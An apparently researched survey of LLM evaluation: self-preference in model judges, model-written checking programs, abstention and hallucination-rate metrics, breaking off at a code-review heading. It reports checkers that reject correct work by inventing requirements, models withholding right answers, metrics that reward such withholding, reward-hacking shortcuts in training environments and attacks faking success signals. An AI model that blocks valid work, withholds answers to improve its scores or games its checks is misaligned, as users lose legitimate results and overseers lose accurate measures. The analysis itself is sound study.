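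*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations. Earlier studies had measured how often a judge preferred its own answer to a better one by another model. The paper kept the question and the better answer, but replaced the judge's own answer with a similarly wrong one from a third model. If the judge chose the third model's answer as often as it had chosen its own, authorship did not explain the mistake.

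On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in their reproductions of four earlier studies. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to reading questions an average 33.5% chance of being the better of the two, but it gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher. On open-ended requests, the remaining bias was about zero for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, but 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The models were choosing between two answers, which may encourage more favouritism than judging a single answer.

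What a developer should do when a judge accepts a wrong answer depends on the cause. If the question is too hard for the judge, another model helps if it makes different mistakes, but not if it has the same weakness.

### Newer models as judges of their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested several recent models as judges of computer programs. Each judge saw a program and a test and had to say whether the program would pass. Running the program gave the correct answer. The ratios below compare how often a judge wrongly passed failing programs written by itself or related models with how often it did so for unrelated models.

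| Judge | Correct verdicts | Own failures | Relatives' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had by far the highest ratio, and the two facts are connected. A judge can't pass more than 100% of its own failures, so GPT-5's ratio of 20 means that it passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures, which made it an excellent filter for other models' programs. A judge that passed 40% of unrelated models' failures could not have a ratio above 2.5, however biased it was.

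GPT-5's own failures may also have been harder to recognise. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three. This is good evidence that general difficulty is not the whole explanation, but a problem can be hard for GPT-5 in particular, and its own failures all come from problems it got wrong. The uncertainty around the figure of 20 is also wider than the published range of 16.6 to 24.6, because the calculation treats each test as independent, while one faulty program can fail many tests at once.

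A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2. The vote didn't eliminate the problem, partly because the judges made some of the same mistakes. On a separate test of following simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but the margin of error was too wide to establish a bias.

University-level proofs gave a different result. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with human experts on proofs by five models. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the flawed proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. But the judges were lenient toward related and unrelated models alike. After adjusting for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the judge, the scores they gave the two groups differed by only −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average includes the many proofs that deserved to pass,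 so the effect on flawed proofs could be somewhat larger, though it is unlikely to be as large as GPT-5's on programs.

Other recent tests, mostly of ratings or preferences, don't show that models generally favour themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own, nine favoured the other model's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against itself. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling the model a transcript was Claude's changed its rating by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The smaller, older Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 didn't rate their own company's code more favourably.

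Models don't seem especially reluctant to accept corrections to their own work either. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) showed four mid-range models edits that a program had confirmed as improvements. The models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The difference could be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a modest bias.

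On all seven tests in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models identified correct answers better than a single model's verdicts did. Agreement was still informative with a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. This supports using other models as checkers, but comparing a panel with one judge doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using different models and how much from using more of them.

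## Frontier models writing their own checking programs

A model can write a program to check answers instead of judging each one itself. The program can check thousands of answers without calling the model again, but a single mistake in it can affect every answer it checks.

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to rewrite an internet address so that each full stop appears inside square brackets. The model solved this correctly, then wrote a check that required the result to contain no full stops. The check rejects every correct result, because the full stops are still there inside the brackets.

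### Writing a checker for 222 tasks

*VerifierBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests this skill on 222 tasks. In 95 of them, a solver has to call the right software functions with the right arguments. In 80, such as handling a customer's request to a shop, it has to leave a database or other environment in the right state. In the other 47, it has to fix a bug in a real software project. The model being tested gets the same instructions and environment as a solver, but it writes a program that accepts or rejects proposed solutions. The researchers then run the program on solutions that the model has not seen.

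Of these 4,993 hidden solutions, 1,566 are correct and 3,427 are wrong. The correct ones include one reference solution per task, 840 variants with cosmetic changes and 504 that reach the goal in a different way. The wrong ones include 2,629 ordinary mistakes and 798 attacks designed to trick the checker, for example by faking a sign of success.

The researchers labelled each solution as right or wrong when they created it, then audited the labels and the original benchmarks' scoring programs. They ran each scoring program on every solution to see whether its verdicts matched the labels and stayed the same across repeated runs. They also confirmed that the records matched the files and that no task had identical inputs with opposite labels. They required each task's solutions to expose any checker that accepted everything, rejected everything or accepted only the reference solution. Finally,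 they deliberately broke the scoring programs in 1,410 ways, such as removing a required check, and confirmed that each change altered the verdict on at least one solution.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. These included all 37 from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, mostly because its scoring program counted skipped tests as passed. The audit can't guarantee that every remaining label is correct, because a label and a scoring program can share a mistake.

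For each task, the researchers calculate the share of right solutions that the model's program accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. They average both shares over all the tasks and combine them into a rescaled form of balanced accuracy:

score = right solutions accepted (%) + wrong solutions rejected (%) − 100

Checking programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 67.7% of correct solutions and rejected 86.3% of incorrect ones, for a score of 54.0. A program that crashes or times out gets no credit, whether the solution was right or wrong, so scores can be negative.

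### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

The main comparison covers 19 models in the same harness, Pi, which is the software that manages a model's calls and gives it access to tools. All 19 wrote programs that rejected wrong solutions more reliably than they accepted right ones. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of right solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones. The table shows four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

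| Model | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.6% | 85.1% | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |

GPT-5.5 accepted far more right solutions than GPT-5.1 and rejected slightly fewer wrong ones. At least one release, GPT-5.4, came between them, six weeks before GPT-5.5 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 10.9 percentage points more of the wrong solutions than GPT-5.5 but accepted 4.8 points fewer of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 10.6 points more of the right solutions than Sol and rejected 1.4 points fewer of the wrong ones, which still left it better than GPT-5.5 on both measures.

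Sol's trade looks good on the benchmark's score, which weights both rates equally, but worse when most solutions are right. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are right, these rates imply that Sol's programs would reject about 11 more wrong solutions than GPT-5.5's but accept about 43 fewer right ones. Astra's would reject about 10 more wrong solutions than GPT-5.5's and accept about 52 more right ones.

GPT-5.6 Terra had almost the same overall rates as Sol (56.5% and 96.3%). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Terra as the everyday model and Sol as the flagship.

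The pattern differs for each kind of task. In this table, the first figure is the share of correct solutions accepted and the second is the share of wrong ones rejected.

| Model | Function calls | Environment state | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 73.9% / 85.2% | 9.8% / 85.4% | 0.0% / 93.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% / 78.2% | 32.3% / 86.7% | 59.1% / 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.5% / 98.7% | 23.0% / 93.1% | 54.5% / 95.6% |
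| GPT-6 Astra | 92.8% / 90.2% | 31.0% / 98.1% | 78.3% / 97.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.2% / 80.6% | 38.6% / 77.9% | 79.5% / 97.5% |

On function calls, Sol caught far more mistakes than GPT-5.5 while rejecting almost no additional correct solutions. Most of the correct solutions Sol rejected were in the environment tasks. On bug fixes, it was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at both catching mistakes and keeping correct solutions. Astra did better than Sol on both measures for environment tasks and bug fixes, but on function calls it accepted 17.1% of attacks, compared with 1.8% for Sol.

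Astra also accepted more right solutions than GPT-5.5 partly because its programs rarely failed to give a verdict. Of the 1,566 right solutions, GPT-5.5's programs rejected 474 and gave no verdict on 146. Astra's programs rejected more, 545, but left only nine without a verdict. If a system keeps only the solutions that a program accepts, it loses a right solution whether the program rejects it or crashes.

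Sol would rank well ahead of Astra on the ratio of wrong to right solutions accepted. Sol's programs accepted 44 wrong solutions and 886 right ones, a ratio of 0.05, while Astra's accepted 228 wrong and 1,012 right, a ratio of 0.23. Sol is the better filter if accepting wrong solutions is very harmful, but its programs accepted 126 fewer right solutions than Astra's.

Each model wrote only one set of programs for the main results, so differences of a few points could be chance. When the researchers had Astra write new sets in Pi, the programs accepted 64.0% of right solutions at low reasoning effort and 66.8% at high effort, compared with 67.4% in the main results. But the same pattern appeared in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, where GPT-5.5's programs accepted 41.2% of right solutions and rejected 89.1% of wrong ones. The corresponding figures were 32.3% and 93.9% for Sol, and 66.2% and 91.8%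 for Astra.

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight language model available when Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It accepted a larger share of right solutions than any other model in Pi, but it rejected fewer wrong ones than any of the four OpenAI models. Its score is almost the same as Sol's, although Sol is much stricter. The older Kimi K2.6 accepted 52.5% of right solutions and rejected 82.7% of wrong ones, so K3 rejected far fewer right solutions and at least as many wrong ones. More than half of this improvement came from bug fixes.

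The models' checking programs performed differently on a task to update a user's profile. Sol's program couldn't read the profile as structured data and rejected all 24 solutions, six right and 18 wrong. Kimi K3's program accepted all six right solutions and only two wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8's program also accepted all six right solutions, but it accepted 12 wrong ones because it didn't properly check that the user's name and email address had stayed the same.

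### Programs that reject everything

Sol's program for the profile task is typical of how these models wrongly reject correct solutions. Among the nine models with task-by-task records, programs that rejected every solution to their task accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's wrongful rejections.

Astra wrote four further sets of programs, at low and high effort in both Pi and Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. In each set, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything, 123 to 135 accepted every right solution, and 16 to 23 accepted only some right solutions. Very few programs therefore had an acceptance rate near Astra's average of about two-thirds.

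Programs that reject everything also raise the average rejection rate. In Pi at low effort, Astra's programs accepted 64.0% of right solutions and rejected 95.0% of wrong ones, and 75 of the programs rejected everything. These figures imply that on the other 147 tasks, the programs accepted about 97% of right solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones. The other three sets give similar results. Astra's programs, at least, seem better at rejecting than accepting only because about a third of them reject everything. Adjusting a cutoff would not fix those programs, because they are broken rather than slightly too strict.

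Security tests can hide a checking program's failure to accept correct answers. On bug fixes, 17 of the 19 models wrote programs that accepted none of the attacks. GPT-5.1 was one of those 17 models, but its programs also accepted no correct fixes.

If a checking program rejects every answer to a task, asking the solver for new answers until one passes doesn't help. Developers who use the program to choose training examples also lose every solution to that task.

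Faulty checkers can also affect training that rewards a model for passing them. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes training environments in which correct solutions earned no reward, sometimes because a check required a particular implementation. A model trained on 3,500 environments from an unscreened collection did clearly worse on average than the paper's own model. Some of the environments also rewarded shortcuts, so wrongful rejections may explain only part of the difference.

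### Requirements that the task doesn't contain

To find out why checking programs reject correct solutions, the researchers read some that Astra had written. One was for a banking task from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). The solver acts as a customer-service agent and has to search about 700 documents for the bank's rules and the available tools. The solver succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state (*Learning on the Job*, 2026).

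In this case, the agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer was closing an account. To guard against unrelated changes, Astra's program rejected any solution that used a tool outside a permitted list. The list left out a tool for looking up the customer's past disputes. The task allows this look-up, which can't change the database, but the program classified it as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and rejected all nine correct solutions without running them.

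Another program had to identify a shop order that contained three office items. It searched for words such as "keyboard", "chair" and "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct solutions.

One of the programs Astra wrote to check fixes for a bug in the web framework Django rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task didn't forbid this. It therefore rejected all four correct fixes, since each changed such a file. Astra's three other programs for this task accepted all four and still rejected all ten wrong fixes, so the ban wasn't needed to catch the wrong ones.

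The researchers traced 119 wrongful rejections by 16 programs to unjustified requirements like these. They chose programs that had failed, so the sample doesn't show how common this cause is.

People make the same mistake when they write tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 bug-fixing problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the problem description. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that didn't define a function with that name would fail.

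OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists overly strict tests among the main causes. Bercovich (2026) argues in *Good Benchmarks* that authors often produce such tests by basing them on their own solution instead of the instructions.

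*VerifierBench* takes its 47 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so if the original tests are too strict, its labels may be wrong for some unusual fixes. The benchmark may also contain few distinct fixes. The four correct solutions to the Django bug, for example, are all versions of one repair. Checking programs might therefore discard more correct solutions in practice, where solvers are likely to take more varied approaches.

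Astra's programs rejected ordinary solutions too. In the main results, counting every solution equally, they accepted 69% of the reference solutions, 68% of the cosmetic variants and 57% of the solutions that took a different approach.

### Why the models' own tests missed these mistakes

A model writing a checking program could test it on solutions it wrote itself. Tests on wrong solutions can't show that the program rejects everything, because it should reject those solutions anyway. A test on a correct solution will expose a mistaken requirement only if the solution violates that requirement.

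In the banking example, Astra's trial solution didn't use the dispute look-up, so it could not have exposed the gap in the list. The program rejected this solution anyway, because Astra had used up its allowance for running code in the environment. Astra submitted the program and acknowledged that it had not finished testing it. The same was true of seven more of the 16 programs, none of which had fully accepted a correct solution during testing.

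The other eight programs passed their tests, but those tests relied on the same assumptions as the programs. For the Django bug, Astra's trial fix changed `query.py`, so it never triggered the ban on `__init__.py`. More trial fixes to the same file would not have helped.

Higher reasoning effort made little difference overall. In Pi, it raised Astra's acceptance of correct solutions by 2.8 percentage points and lowered its rejection of wrong ones by 2.3. In Claude Code, both rates fell by less than a point. On function calls in Pi, the high-effort programs accepted 63 more correct solutions but 125 more wrong ones.

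One possible reason is that each model could run code in the environment only 20 times per task. In Pi, Astra exceeded this limit on 77 of the 127 environment and bug-fixing tasks at high effort, compared with four at low effort. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, it reached the limit before writing any of the program. The researchers suggest reserving some of these runs for testing the finished program, but they did not try this.

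The harness often had a larger effect. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 75.8% of right solutions and rejected 90.4% of wrong ones, up from 67.7% and 86.3% in Pi. Its score of 66.2 in Claude Code was the highest in the study. Sol accepted 56.8% of right solutions in Pi but only 32.3% in Codex, where it also rejected a slightly smaller share of wrong ones.

Some of these differences come from how the models built their programs. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of earbuds. In Claude Code, Opus carried out the exchange to see the expected result, and its program accepted all nine correct solutions. In Pi, its program relied on replaying an exchange that Opus had never successfully run, and the program accepted none of them. The two harnesses also used different reasoning settings, so the harness itself may not explain the whole difference.

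### Programs and direct verdicts

A model that writes overly strict programs may still be lenient when it judges answers directly. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models giving direct verdicts were more reliable at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, the opposite of the overall result for written programs. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected very few valid proofs when it judged them directly in Kong and colleagues' study, but its programs in Pi failed to accept nearly a third of right solutions.

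Proofs and software tasks are too different for these rates to be compared directly. But a checking program has to cover every acceptable form of a solution before any solution is available, while a model reading a solution can recognise a valid form that wasn't specified in advance. A model's rank on *VerifierBench* may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it judges answers directly.

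## Declining to answer, and the "hallucination rate"

A model can filter its own answers by saying that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. This can remove right answers as well as wrong ones, but a withheld answer normally isn't recorded, so nobody can check whether it would have been right. Most tests therefore count only the answers a model gives and the questions it declines. The "hallucination rate", a widely reported summary of those counts, can improve when a model withholds right answers.

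### Three measures from one test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy ones. Models answer without searching the web. They are told to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

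A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply saying the model isn't certain counts as declining. A hedged reply can count as declining even if it contains the right answer. In an example from the grading instructions, the question is who proposed a certain thought experiment, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. A model that says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, is graded as declining.

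If a model gets c questions right, p partly right and i wrong, and declines a, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The first two measures divide by all the questions. The hallucination rate divides by only the questions the model did not get right, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong. The number of questions out of 100 that a model answers wrongly is the hallucination rate, as a fraction, multiplied by the difference between 100 and the accuracy percentage.

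The table does this for five models on the original questions. The figures for the first three come from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Those for the two Fable models come from a later Artificial Analysis article (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
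| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 48% | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 81% | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 both answer about 22 questions in 100 wrongly, but Fable 5 gets four times as many right. When Fable 5 gives an answer, it is right about three times in four, while Haiku is right about two times in five. Fable 5 still has a much higher hallucination rate, because it has only 35 questions in the denominator and Haiku has 84. (The launch article also gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place, which would make about 24 wrong answers.)

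The rate does measure something useful. When Haiku can't give the right answer, it usually declines to answer, and a larger system could then search for it. Jackson and colleagues recommend models of this kind for work with tools. But the two models' rates cover different questions. Fable 5's rate covers the 35 questions it failed despite its extensive knowledge, while Haiku's covers 84, including many that Fable 5 can answer.

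A rise in the rate is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's rate climbed to 50% because the model answers more often when it is unsure, and presents this as a reliability concern. It may be one, but the rate can also rise because a model has learned the answers to questions it used to decline.

### Withheld answers that would have been right

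Suppose we could force each model to answer every question, and so find out what it had been withholding. Here are three hypothetical models on 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right if forced to answer | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 33% | 33% |
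| Net score | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Models B and C have identical scores on all three measures. B could answer more questions correctly than C, but it withholds a third of its correct answers, while C withholds none. A developer would want to make B less cautious and train C on more facts, but couldn't tell from the three published numbers which model needs which change.

Models A and B know the same amount and give the same 20 wrong answers, but B has the lower hallucination rate because it withholds 20 right answers. In terms of catch rate and loss rate, and leaving out partly right answers:

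hallucination rate = W × (1 − catch rate) / (W + R × loss rate)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers the model would give if it had to answer every question. When the loss rate is zero, the hallucination rate is 1 minus the catch rate. As the loss rate rises, the denominator grows and the hallucination rate falls. Losing right answers therefore makes the hallucination rate look better, even though it worsens the wrong-to-right ratio on a list.

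The net score does fall when a model withholds a right answer, which makes it a better single summary. It assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t/(1 + t). This threshold is 50% for the net score, 33% if a wrong answer loses half a point, and 90% if it loses nine. The models' instructions don't include the scoring rule, so a model that follows them literally and declines whenever it is in doubt could lose points.

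Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers per 100 than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so their net scores are level. Fable 5 is the better choice if a wrong answer loses more than one point, and Fable 5.1 is better if it loses less. If the two models knew the same facts, about half the answers that Fable 5 withheld and Fable 5.1 gave were right, but Fable 5.1 may know more.

Jackson and colleagues point out another weakness of the net score. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. None came close to declining every question, but one declined 58% of them.

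### The current version

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower even though they haven't changed. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on the new version. The difference between the two means it answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly and declines or partly answers the other nine. Its hallucination rate works out at about 57%.

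Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%, so each answers at most about four questions in 100 wrongly. But neither is in the top three for net score, so their net scores are no higher than the third-place score of 64. At a 4% hallucination rate, that means each gets at most about 66% of questions right, at least 13 points below Fable 5.2. Each declines or only partly answers about a third of the questions or more. They may lack the answers to those questions, or they may have many of the answers and not give them.

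The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that size and accuracy on this test are strongly related among models with public weights, so LFM3-1.7B presumably knows few of the answers and declines nearly all the questions. By hallucination rate alone, it still looks far more reliable than Fable 5.2.

The hallucination rate also affects overall rankings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10 of the 100 points in the company's general index are for accuracy on this test and 5 are for a low hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of these 15 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

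Under this formula, Fable 5.2 could raise its score by withholding right answers. It earns about 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.1 for its hallucination rate. If it withheld right answers to three in every 100 questions and changed nothing else, it would lose 0.3 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate would fall to 50%, adding nearly 0.4 points. The gain is tiny, but a reliability score shouldn't reward withholding right answers.

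### Forcing an answer

Researchers can directly find out what a model withholds by asking it the same question twice, with and without the option to decline. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested 11 models this way on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In the forced version, the model reasoned and then had to choose an option. In the other version, it first listed the information it needed, rated its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9.

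Şenol also ran a smaller test with five of the models on 300 questions from Natural Questions, which require a short written answer instead of a choice between options. The table gives averages per 100 questions.

| | TruthfulQA, forced | TruthfulQA, may decline | Natural Questions, forced | Natural Questions, may decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.9 | 78.7 | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| Wrong | 13.1 | 8.9 | 41.2 | 27.4 |
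| Declined | 0 | 12.3 | 0 | 17.0 |

On TruthfulQA, 68.7% of the withheld answers would have been right. The models were right about 87% of the time when forced to answer, so they chose which questions to decline somewhat better than chance. They withheld about 29% of their wrong answers (the catch rate) and about 10% of their right ones (the loss rate), or about two right answers for every wrong one.

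The tradeoff was much better on Natural Questions, where the models avoided about 14 wrong answers per 100 and lost a net three right ones. They caught about a third of the wrong answers, a share only slightly higher than on TruthfulQA, but there were three times as many to catch, which is the base-rate effect again. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format may also matter, because models can guess correctly, so some of the "right" answers they withheld there were probably lucky.

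For the same reason, a model that is already accurate loses more right answers for each wrong one it avoids by declining to answer. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5.5 lost about 3.5 right answers for each wrong one avoided, while the much older and smaller Llama 3 8B lost about 1.8. However, TruthfulQA is a poor guide to differences between models, since GPT-5.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, were almost equally accurate when forced to answer (89.5% and 89.1%).

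In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) compared five policies on the same questions, using three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages of text. When the passages contained the answer, the models answered 91.7% of questions if the prompt didn't mention declining, and 79.3% if it told them to decline when the passages were insufficient. With that instruction, they withheld 378 answers they had given without it, and 45.8% of those had been right. Without the instruction, about 57% of all their answers were right, so the models chose what to withhold only a little better than chance.

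Setiawan also edited some passages to support a false answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. In these cases the model should have declined to answer. The next table shows how often three of the policies failed to decline, and how often they withheld answers when the passages were sound. The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly under the simple instruction, so its first figure is zero by definition.

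| Policy | Answered despite a false passage | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to decline if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 0% |
| Also decline if the model's answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Also decline if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The two stricter policies protected the models from false passages almost equally well, but comparing the two answers lost half of the right ones, while checking the passages lost under a third. A test that used only false passages would have ranked comparing the answers first. Larger models may well do better at all of this, but Setiawan did not test any.

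### Do larger and newer models decline less?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 study in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that they do. It compared models of different sizes from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, with and without post-training, on tasks of varying difficulty that included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. The researchers sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

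Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct replies. They also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an early model would have given none. For several of the later models, wrong answers made up more than 60% of the replies that were not correct, and the rest avoided the question. People who checked the replies often accepted wrong ones as right.

That 60% has the same denominator as the hallucination rate, so it rises partly because the models got more questions right. Early models that had not learned to follow instructions could also avoid a question by going off topic, which doesn't require any awareness of what they know. The study is still good evidence that training can lead models to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have avoided, but its newest model was GPT-4, from 2023, so it can't show how current models behave.

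Newer models have often given more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score on AA-Omniscience, with 36 right answers and 31 wrong ones per 100 questions. On the same version of the test, Fable 5 had 65 right and 22 wrong. It also declined fewer questions, so the improvement probably came mostly from greater factual knowledge.

Google's models probably did improve by abstaining more. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, which makes about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Its net score of 33 and hallucination rate of about 50% imply roughly 55 right answers and 22 wrong ones. The newer model therefore cut wrong answers by nearly half without giving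 fewer right ones.

### Questions about things that don't exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". They made these by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Since there is nothing to know about these inventions, a model should always decline. Their hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which a model doesn't decline, so it can't be compared with the rate from AA-Omniscience.

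Jung and Gonen asked whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. The table averages their published rates over these four kinds of question, with terms and names combined.

| Family | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7B: 21%, 4B: 13%, 8B: 9%, 14B: 7%, 32B: 18% |
| Llama | 3.1 8B: 8%, 3.3 70B: 22% |
| Gemma | 2 9B: 15%, 3 12B: 71% |
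| Gemini Flash | 2.5: 23%, 3.5: 16%, 3.6: 21% |

Neither model size nor release date predicts the result well. Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters and got much worse beyond that. The large Llama model did worse than the small one on seven of the eight measures, though it also comes from a later release. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved on 2.5 Flash, but 3.6 Flash lost much of that gain. Gemma 3 was far worse than Gemma 2.

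These rates measure only how often a model fails to decline when it should. To see how often models also decline questions about real things, Jung and Gonen asked eight of them about common ones. Most declined far more often on the invented things, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which did best on the invented things, also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their success came from being more likely to decline in general. Some of those refusals were reasonable, since a question about where a scientific term "took place" may have no answer.

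The eight models did not include the largest Qwen and Llama models, so it is unclear whether those have worse discrimination or just answer more readily. A larger model has learned more real terms, and a tendency to answer that helps with those would hurt it here.

The hallucination rate depended heavily on how the question was worded. Averaged over six models on the full set, it was 16.2% when the models were asked whether something existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. The models often had enough information to recognize that the thing was made up, but didn't use it when the question assumed the thing was real.

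A reply that declines to answer can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found made-up or incorrect claims in 17% of them. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017.

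## Two filters at work: code review and the screening of medical studies

When a filter rejects something good, the harm depends on who sees the rejected items. Language models now review code and screen medical studies, and the two jobs differ in this respect.

A language model used for code review reads a proposed change to a program and comments on possible bugs. The programmer sees every comment, so good code is seldom lost when the model objects to it. But each false alarm takes time to check, and programmers who get too many stop reading the comments.

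A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, often a medical one. The reviewers start with a broad search, then read the abstracts and discard studies that don't qualify. If a model does this screening alone, people read only the studies it keeps. They spend a little time reading any irrelevant study it keeps, but they never see a relevant study it discards, and the review may reach a different conclusion without it.

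### OpenAI's code reviewer

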